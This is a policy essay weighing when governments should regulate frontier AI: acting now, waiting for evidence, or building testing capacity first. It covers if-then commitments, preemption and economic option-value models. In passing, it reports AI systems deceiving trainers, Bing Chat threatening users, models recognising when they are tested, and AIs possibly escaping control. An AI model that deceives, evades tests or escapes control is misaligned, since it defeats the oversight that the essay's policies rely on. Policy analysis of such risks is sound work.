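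Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. In their view, transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection meet this standard. Licences and bans on openly released models do not, because they might help to contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That objection would apply even to a licensing law that was likely to reduce risk.

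Their warning about made-up precision is fair, but a government that refuses to estimate a probability still has to decide. If it rejects licensing, it is betting that the danger is small, that licences would not reduce it enough, or that freedom matters more. Their forecast assumes that organisations will test AI in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. That is less reassuring when the test itself goes wrong, as in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

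Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. In a passage quoted by Downes, a blogger who disagrees with the essay, they write that extraordinary interventions tend to restrict activity because of anticipated harm, limit people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal processes of government.

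Regulators ground unsafe aircraft and refuse unsafe drugs before anyone dies, so a rule doesn't seem extraordinary just because it addresses anticipated harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this comparison in 2026. Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* reports that he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail high safety standards. However, engineers know far more about testing an aircraft than anyone knows about testing a frontier model, which weakens the comparison.

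### How much evidence a rule should need

If governments know too little about AI, they could try to learn more before they restrict anything. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argues that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. It warns that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

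They proposed several ways to get that understanding. Researchers would study marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Developers would disclose more about their models, perhaps through a public register. Laboratory tests and reports of real misuse would provide early warning. Experts would also draw up a blueprint matching possible discoveries, such as a particular dangerous ability, with suitable policies. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it does.

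Newsom wrote in his veto message that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science", but also that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep existing rules until they understood the marginal risks.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent people from ever getting it. Companies know the most about their own systems and have reasons not to share what they know. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster, a record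 that led engineers to neglect safety warnings before it exploded on its tenth launch.

Casper and colleagues argue that industries have historically asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues set these statements beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 from members of Congress and ask readers to guess which is which. They describe similar campaigns over acid rain and the ozone layer. They also found that five of the 2024 proposal's seventeen signatories, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the proposal did not disclose.

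These cases show that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is always wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that a particular rule would prevent one. The early research on ozone and climate is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted damage before they could detect it. But Casper and colleagues chose dangers that turned out to be real, just as critics of early regulation choose rules that turned out badly, so a legislator can't learn from either set of examples how often early alarms are right.

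The disagreement is smaller in practice than the rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports would produce the missing knowledge. Bommasani and colleagues asked for many similar measures, although Casper and colleagues are much clearer that the law should require them.

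There is still no agreement on what counts as enough evidence for a restriction. If legislators never decide, opponents can keep asking for a little more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts observed harm as evidence, along with prediction and analysis based on technical methods and historical experience. By that standard, a government could sometimes restrict a model before anyone had been hurt. The blueprint would also help, as long as its drafters named the triggers precisely and in advance.

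### Whether the danger will give warning

Leicht says his argument assumes that AI will become more dangerous fairly smoothly, without a sudden jump that skips warning shots, the smaller incidents that reveal a danger before a disaster. He grants that some serious scholars disagree, and that his case is less persuasive if they are right.

The events of 2026 partly meet this condition, giving advocates the real incidents Leicht had hoped they could point to. In April, Winter and Bullock cited reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face followed in July. Both were serious warnings short of catastrophe, and they changed opinions. Open Magazine says Mythos put pressure even on President Trump, who had resisted regulation. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interviewer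 tells Leicht that AI's political prominence feels very different from six months earlier.

But Mythos was not an example of smooth progress. Lawfare describes it as a warning shot and a jump in capability, and says later jumps could lead to a crackdown or leave governments with no choice but to accept a model's role in society. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. The world had time to react partly because of one company's choices, and another developer might choose differently.

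People also have to learn of a warning and agree on what it means. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two other incidents, from May and June 2026, that came to light only later, and it identifies gaps in the duty to report such incidents. In *Best practices already exist*, the head of CeSIA recalls that some safety researchers had expected development to stop once there was evidence of AI deceiving its trainers. When Anthropic published an experiment on such behaviour, experts were debating within days whether it counted as such evidence, and development continued.

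A warning that everyone recognises can still produce the wrong response. *Warning Shots Risk in the Age of Epistemological Collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Less than a year later, Congress passed a law that put billions of dollars into American education. Legislators acted quickly, but they did so to speed up research, and a frightening AI system built by a rival country could prompt the same response.

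The American government was not ready for the warnings of 2026 either. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House intervened over Mythos with no specific authority to block a model and no fixed thresholds for doing so. Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Holding back binding rules did not keep the government out of release decisions, and it left officials to make them without legal limits.

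Even if the danger grows gradually, waiting is safe only if governments can legislate faster than it grows. On Green-Lowe's optimistic schedule, it takes about 29 months to get from the introduction of a bill to working rules. If Congress had introduced a bill in April 2026, when Mythos became news, the rules would take effect around September 2028.

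## The case for building government capacity first

Much of Green-Lowe's 29-month schedule goes to hiring staff and drafting regulations after Congress has passed a law. A government could do some of that work before anyone knows which restrictions it will need. The third group in this debate wants it to build this capacity to regulate first.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, make the fullest case for this in *Radical Optionality*. They ask readers to accept four assumptions:

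1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how society should manage them.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until transformative AI exists.

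The second assumption is their reason for avoiding heavy rules now, since legislators would probably guess wrong. The third and fourth are their reasons for preparing anyway. Their recommendations include reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, security standards for AI companies and better hiring. Some of these are legal duties, but these duties mostly require companies to disclose information rather than restrict what they build.

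The "radical" part is the scale. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on such measures. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. They don't put a value on the benefit, but it would have to be very large. For a $1 billion programme, the expected benefit would be $1 trillion, so success would have to be worth:

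$1 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $20 trillion

That isn't absurd if the programme would improve a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution. But the tenth billion may add much less than the first, because an agency can only absorb so many new people and projects. The calculation also leaves out harm. Winter and Bullock accept this, and apply their argument only to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, so someone still has to work out which measures those are. Political capital is also limited, so a campaign for a testing institute may use up goodwill that advocates wanted for something else.

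### Why this differs from waiting

If a government does nothing until the danger is clear, Winter and Bullock think it will probably be too late for a proportionate response, because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers all take years. They add that institutions are bad at anticipating exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year, a rate that makes an industry about nine times as large after ten years.

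They also expect an unprepared government to overreact once it notices the danger. Events in the two months after their essay came out on 20 April 2026 partly tested this prediction. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the Trump administration was considering by early May whether to require government clearance before companies released certain frontier models. The president's economic adviser compared the idea to the government's review of new drugs. The executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme instead.

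The government acted more abruptly on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer to comply. The government cited national security powers but gave no specific details of its concern. Fortune (2026) reported about two weeks later that the government had relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5.

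Outsiders can't tell whether the order was excessive without knowing the government's reasons. But export controls are an imprecise way to address a problem with a particular model. An agency with its own testers and a narrower power might have been able to ask for a specific fix.

### Institutes before rules

Leicht reached a similar conclusion in 2024, arguing that advocates should have used the political attention that followed ChatGPT's release to fund AI safety institutes and write them into law. These government bodies test advanced models and study their risks. Leicht thought they had developed real expertise while provoking much less opposition than regulation did, since critics mostly objected to particular mandates and not to the institutes themselves. He also expected their recommendations to carry weight in the next policy window, when measures that had been politically out of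 reach could pass.

The British institute supports his case. It receives about ten times as much money as its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Bullock (2026) credits it with early successes. CAISI has had a harder time. In 2024 Leicht warned that its dependence on a contested executive order by President Biden made it vulnerable. By 2026 no law had established it, although Broadband Breakfast reported that a draft bill would do so and give it $300 million over three years.

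A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed had a similar weakness. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to tell the government about their safety tests and security. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, a law on defence production. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's order.

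So building government capacity may be easier than restricting companies, but the next president could easily undo it. An act of Congress would last longer, though its advocates face much the same delays as Green-Lowe.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

Even a well-prepared government has to decide when to act. Winter and Bullock suggest if-then commitments as one way to settle this in advance. In law, these would be duties that take effect only when a stated capability appears or a stated event occurs. Transformer noted in 2024 that Bommasani and colleagues' proposed blueprint closely resembles this idea.

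Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. His example is an AI model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger is the model's ability to give a malicious person a substantial chance, say over 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky imagines this person having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

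The next step is to test for that ability. Ideally, researchers would give such people the model and compare them with a control group, but nobody could run this experiment because it would involve making real weapons. Researchers could instead set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or have a human expert play the part of a future AI to find the hardest steps. The most common tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry, are much easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably safe, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous.

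If a model reaches the trigger, the developer must release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model or even store it, so it would probably have to pause development as its model neared the trigger.

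For enforcement, Karnofsky looked first to company boards and outside auditors, and eventually to regulators. He thought companies should experiment before governments wrote rules, and that practices might be mature enough for regulation "as soon as two or so years from now", or around late 2026.

Karnofsky thinks such a commitment could be an appealing compromise. People who expect the danger soon would expect important safeguards soon, and those who think it will never come would expect to do little beyond running the tests. If-then commitments don't suit every risk, though. Karnofsky says harms that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that it may be better to react to them as they appear.

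One weakness is that triggers are hard to measure. A tester can miss an ability that better prompts or extra tools would bring out, or mistake memorised answers for ability. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. A commitment can take effect when the trigger seems close, but someone then has to judge when it is close enough. That judgement gets harder once models pass the easy tests, because further tests are expensive and their results are often ambiguous. The developers that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 faced roughly this problem.

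Companies can also rewrite a commitment when it becomes a burden. Anthropic had promised to pause deployment and development if necessary to meet its safety standards, but it dropped that promise in a new version of its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports two of the company's justifications. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. It also said the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

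Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, had written in 2024 that this was a time for "experimenting and prototyping", and that developers could include escape clauses in case a careless rival was about to overtake them. But a promise offers little protection if the company can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep.

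A law would partly solve this, because a company could not change it alone and domestic rivals would have to follow it too. If legislators passed it in advance, they would also not have to start a new bill after the trigger. But developers would still have an incentive to avoid finding dangerous abilities, and that incentive might grow if finding one had legal consequences. An if-then law would therefore need competent testers who do not work for the developer, which is a strong reason to build government capacity first.

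### What preemption would close off

Keeping options open can also mean opposing a law. In 2025 a budget bill before Congress included a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. This is a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The final version of the moratorium would have lasted only five years, exempted some state laws and applied only to states that accepted certain federal broadband money.

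Winter and Bullock think the federal government should have the main responsibility for frontier AI, and that it will almost certainly have to override some state laws. But they object to banning state laws first and passing federal ones later. Only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would have been unlikely either to repeal the moratorium on state laws or to replace it with a substantial federal law. Congress can still override a state law that turns out badly, but if it has already banned state laws when a danger appears, the states can do nothing until Congress acts.

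One weakness of this argument is that a Congress that rarely passes laws might also fail to override a bad state law. Winter and Bullock accept that their approach would be hard to carry out, but reply that Congress usually preempts state law through a bill that also creates federal rules. States can also sometimes correct their own mistakes. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one before any court had ruled on it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The state acted under pressure from lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

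Technology companies worry more about conflicting state rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, gives the example of some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. That problem is real but has little to do with how companies build frontier models. Winter and Bullock call the fear of conflicting rules for frontier development "almost purely hypothetical" and would wait to see which state laws cause problems before overriding them.

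Supporters of preemption tried again in the annual defence bill in December 2025 and failed. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* attributes both defeats to people across the political spectrum who opposed blocking state laws without a strong federal alternative. The FRONTIER Act fits Winter and Bullock's principle better, because it would restrict new state duties mainly in areas where it also creates federal ones.

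### Whether governments would misuse the capacity

Libertarians object that a government with more power to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should oversee the agencies, and that most of the measures they propose, such as better hiring, are too mild to do much damage. They admit that excessive reporting duties could become a burden. They could also cite the order against Fable 5, since the government took two models offline using powers it already had, and keeping CAISI small would not have prevented that.

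Flexible powers could also weaken democratic control. An agency that can update its own rules may keep up with AI, but legislators no longer vote on each change. If the agency skips public consultation to save time, people also lose a chance to object. Winter and Bullock would limit what agencies can decide, and argue that an unprepared government might do something much less democratic. They cite a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that the United States will ban private work on transformative AI and take over its development, perhaps in 2027 or 2028.

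A reader who commented on Bullock's article raised a more practical problem. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates much of the technology industry, serve at the president's pleasure. The reader thinks this makes it very hard to build an expert staff independent of politics. The ruling arguably gives voters more control, because they elect the president, but the expertise may not survive a change of government.

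Winter and Bullock take deliberate abuse more seriously, so they leave wider emergency powers off their list. They discuss a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. The department took or threatened steps such as cutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to modify a model, which a government might also need to do quickly in a real emergency. They suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also favour forms of capacity, such as safety testing, that help a government protect its citizens more than they help it threaten them.

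Others think private bodies could do most of the oversight. Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, have proposed systems in which private regulators oversee AI companies. Winter and Bullock like much of this, but point out that both proposals rely on a competent government office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones. An industry group also can't force a company to follow its standards if the company leaves. This reply is convincing, since even these proposals for private governance need some public capacity.

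### If the danger comes quickly

Capacity alone does not restrain anyone, which is a more serious problem and one that Winter and Bullock discuss much less. An agency could have excellent staff, detailed reports and a test showing that a model is dangerous, but no power to stop the model's release. Winter and Bullock reassure libertarians by avoiding strong new powers, but this also leaves the government with little to use in an emergency.

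Preparation would shorten the delay but not remove it. Even if it halved the 20 or so months that Green-Lowe's schedule allows for putting a law into effect, Congress would still need six to nine months to pass the law, for a total of about 16 to 19 months. If a model became dangerous within a few months, the result would be much the same as if the government had waited.

The order against Fable 5 shows that the American government can sometimes act within hours. But it depended on officials choosing to use a power over foreign nationals, and that power might not stop a company from running a dangerous model internally with American staff.

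Bullock accepts that his approach does not go far enough for people who are confident that strict rules would do more good than harm, but thinks they should still prefer it to the status quo. He is probably right, as long as politicians do not treat a new testing institute as a substitute for strict rules. He also admits that people may disagree about when AI has become advanced enough to need regulation.

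Congress could reduce both problems by passing an if-then law now, with a power to block releases that takes effect only when a model reaches a specified trigger. But legislators would have to choose the trigger while they know little about the danger. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that it was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments. He also warned against assuming that if-then commitments would be good enough to contain extremely dangerous abilities if these arrived within a few years.

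## What waiting is worth

A legislature that knows little about a danger can decide now or later, when it may know more. Economists have studied that choice since the 1970s, mostly for dams, mines and greenhouse gases. Their work identifies the facts that the choice depends on, though it does not settle what to do about AI.

### Why waiting can pay

Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company mine a wild valley. It expects the mine to be worth slightly more than the preserved valley, so a simple comparison favours mining. But people may learn next year that the valley is worth far more than they thought. If the government has kept the valley, it can still choose either use then, a choice it loses by allowing the mine. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that being able to choose later gives preservation extra value,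 even for someone who does not mind taking risks. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, the commitment is hard to undo, and there is a chance to learn more. A government gains nothing by waiting if it can reverse its decision without loss, or if it will know no more next year than it does today.

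Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a parallel theory for business, known as real options, in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm that can build a factory whenever it likes holds something like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should build only if the factory's expected value exceeds its cost by at least the option's value.

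Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, applied the theory to pollution. In his simplest model, a government can pay once to stop a pollutant for good, while the harm from each ton rises and falls unpredictably. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis says to act once the expected harm equals the cost. Pindyck finds that the harm should be larger than that by a factor of γ/(γ − 1). If the harm has no upward or downward trend, γ is the solution above 1 of this equation, where σ is the yearly volatility of the harm and r is the discount rate:

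½σ²γ(γ − 1) = r

With a volatility of 20% and a discount rate of 4%, the equation becomes 0.02 × γ(γ − 1) = 0.04, so γ and the factor are both 2. The government should wait until the expected harm is twice the cost of stopping it. This test would rule out many policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

### Irreversible rules and irreversible harm

Pindyck's result depends on what he assumes people can undo. He describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". A power company that has installed smoke-cleaning equipment cannot get the money back, which is a reason to wait before requiring it. But pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. A government that holds pollution down can allow more later.

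Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger. Pindyck summarises work by Charles Kolstad on a pollutant that never decays. If the policy has no sunk costs (costs that can't be recovered), faster learning is a reason to pollute less now. If some of the costs are sunk, uncertainty could be a reason to pollute either less or more now. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003), a working paper from the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, similarly finds that irreversible warming makes early action more valuable if there is any chance of reaching a point of no return. It also finds that sunk investments reduce this added value.

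In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always means a longer delay in adopting a pollution policy, because adoption commits society to all of the policy's future costs at once, whereas waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. He concedes that treating every cost as sunk may be extreme.

The comparison with climate change fits the most serious AI risks poorly. Carbon dioxide builds up gradually, but an AI system might escape human control in a single incident, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Waiting another month might therefore do no harm or an enormous amount.

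AI rules also differ in how easily governments can undo them. The American limits on the speed of exported computers lasted in some form until 2006, while Colorado replaced its AI law within about two years. A government could probably end a reporting duty with little difficulty, but if a licensing system drove developers abroad, repealing it might not bring them back.

### An illustrative example

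The numbers here are invented. Suppose a rule costs 10 and has a 30% chance of proving necessary, in which case it yields 50. Acting now is worth:

0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5

A government that waits finds out whether the rule is necessary and pays for it only if it is. But it may find out too late. If q is the chance of still acting in time, waiting is worth:

0.3 × q × (50 − 10) = 12q

If the government is certain to act in time, waiting is worth 12 and acting now is worth 5. The difference is 7 because waiting avoids a 70% chance of spending 10 on an unnecessary rule. If the probability that the government acts in time is q, waiting is worth 12q, so it is better than acting now only if q exceeds 5/12, or about 42%.

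If q is only 30%, waiting is worth 3.6. The government could spend 1 on staff and testing to raise q to 60%, and waiting would then be worth 12 × 0.6 − 1 = 6.2. Or it could pass an easily repealed rule now. If an unnecessary rule has an even chance of being repealed before it imposes its costs, the early rule is worth 0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 8.5.

All of this assumes that the government eventually learns the truth. Suppose instead that its evidence points the right way only 80% of the time, and that it has the same chance, q, of acting on a false alarm as on a real one. Waiting is then worth:

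q × (0.3 × 0.8 × 40 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 10) = 8.2q

Waiting is now better than acting only if q is above 61%. Poor evidence also makes repeal less useful, because the government may repeal a rule it needs.

| Choice | Value if the evidence is always right | Value if the evidence is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no chance of repeal | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Wait, with q at 30% | 3.6 | 2.5 |
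| Build capacity first, raising q to 60% | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Act now, with an even chance of repeal if the rule looks unnecessary | 8.5 | 6.6 |

Each side can get its preferred answer from values that look reasonable. Green-Lowe expects a law to take at least 29 months to work, so he would put q low, which favours acting now. Leicht expects AI to become dangerous gradually and with warning. If that puts q at 80%, and early rules are impossible to repeal, waiting is worth 9.6 and acting now is worth 5.

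Winter and Bullock think governments are unprepared but could fix this cheaply, which makes building capacity worth more than acting now or waiting. Their case also needs good evidence, because if the evidence is 80% accurate, building capacity is worth less than acting now. Government testers could improve the evidence and speed up the response.

The repealable rule does best in both columns. With perfect evidence, it is worth more than building capacity if the chance of repeal is above about 17%. A law that expires after a few years unless legislators renew it might meet that threshold, although rules can become entrenched. A government could also pass such a rule and build capacity at the same time.

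Small changes to the numbers can reverse the ranking. If the chance that the rule is necessary falls from 30% to 25%, acting now is worth 2.5, while waiting is worth 3 with q at 30%. If the chance stays at 30% but an unnecessary rule does 15 units of damage instead of 10, acting now is worth 1.5. People who distrust any such probabilities may prefer to compare how much they would regret each choice.

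### Economic models of AI regulation

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen, but the longer none does, the more confident people become that none will. If a disaster does happen, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after discovering that they harm learning.

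A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting trapped:

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss if trapped

Here μ is the probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman set these at 20%, 5% and 50% in a simple example, so switching is worthwhile only if the yearly gain exceeds 0.5% of the loss. Sectors with the least potential for damage switch first.

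Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. A better technology should therefore spread more slowly, partly because it can do more damage. At the model's discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% annually has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If the loss grows by 3.8%, its present value is 500. The 60-year figure depends heavily on the growth rate being just below the discount rate, so it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast.

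Firms in the model adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The government can slow them down with taxes, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. So the model supports waiting to use AI, but not waiting to regulate it. The taxes or bans have to be in place before anyone knows whether they are necessary.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. They make this assumption partly for simplicity, and they argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) considers what happens if regulators learn from real-world use instead. Delay then postpones both the benefits and the discovery of harms, so faster adoption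 is generally better, especially if society can reverse it.

Both assumptions are plausible for some harms. Wide use is a good way to discover that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, because the mistakes are frequent and a company can correct them, but it is a terrible way to discover that a model can help someone start a pandemic. Limits on adoption would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, because it involved an unreleased model.

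Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a compromise in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. A regulator would either allow a release or first require a trial with a limited number of users, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. They prefer this to a tax because developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society, and a regulator cannot observe developers' true beliefs. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a limited trial.

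In their model, harm to other people rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial does little damage. That assumption is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but an AI system capable of escaping might need only one opportunity. A regulator also cannot withdraw an AI model whose weights are already public.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes. The regulator sets an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a firm can scale up the technology in each period based on what people have learned so far. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns privately and however much more risk it would accept than society. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is also the only one that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

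The result is a serious answer to the fear that early rules will become outdated, because the rule is designed to change with the evidence. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), points out that regulators often cannot know how quickly an industry will learn about a danger, or whether it can learn at all.

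### Using the time to make AI safer

Waiting may also reduce the danger itself if researchers use the time to make AI safer. Gan (2026) asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* how productive this research would have to be. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and, so that rivals do not catch up, to delay development by no more than a year.

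In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too risky without new safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. A developer that used all its computing power for safety research would need about 17 months to do this. The schedule allows 30 months, with 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. But if safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the work takes about 34 months, which is longer than the schedule allows, and no policy can keep both promises.

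The best time for a pause is also unclear. Safety research may be more productive later, when researchers have stronger models to study, but a late pause does nothing about the risks people have already run. One policy that Gan examines starts with safety research and then repeats the original development path a few months late. Growing computing power makes this easier. If computing power doubles every six months, a developer that would have used half of its computing power for this research can do the same work a year later with an eighth, and use much of the rest for safety.

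The plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity for which it works, compared with 75% at full speed and the scenario's assumed productivity. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, so they are more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting the size of the benefit.

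Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is much less willing to wait. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If the initial risk is low, he advises launching as soon as possible, unless safety research is advancing exceptionally fast, in which case a delay of a couple of months may be worthwhile (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*). Someone who also cares about future generations would usually accept a longer delay, because those generations would lose everything in a catastrophe too.

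### Whether waiting brings knowledge

In 2023 many public figures signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the letter now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in early June 2026, the month before OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face. The breach was not a catastrophe, and a pause in 2023 may still have been too early. But a few years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. With Acemoglu and Lensman's settings, three such years would lower the probability that a disaster lies ahead only from 20% to about 18%.

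People have learned a lot since 2023 about what AI can do, including from Mythos and from tests of whether AI can help with biological weapons. This kind of knowledge helps a government decide whether a danger is real.

Progress on controlling AI is harder to see. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Leading experts still disagree about the size of the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about the threat, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who think such fears are overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing. Muehlhauser described a similar lack of agreement in 2021.

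Some evidence may become less reliable over time as models get better at recognising when they are being tested, so a government that waits could end up with worse evidence than it has now.

According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting to act on climate policy can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if learning is slow and tipping points may arrive fast. AI looks closer to the second case. Gan writes that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that rate, it would grow about 28-fold during the 29 months of Green-Lowe's optimistic schedule.

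Computing power is not the same as capability, though. Better AI can also help safety researchers, and Amodei argues that today's models make their work far more productive than it was a few years ago. The claim that capabilities are outpacing understanding is reasonable, but it remains a judgement because nobody has a measure of understanding comparable to computing power.

Governments that wait learn least about how the rules themselves would work. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (Van Wijnbergen and Willems, 2012) argues that even people who doubt that humans cause global warming have a reason to cut emissions, because the cuts would help them find out whether humans are the cause. Similarly, a government could learn more about audits by requiring a few than by watching new models appear.

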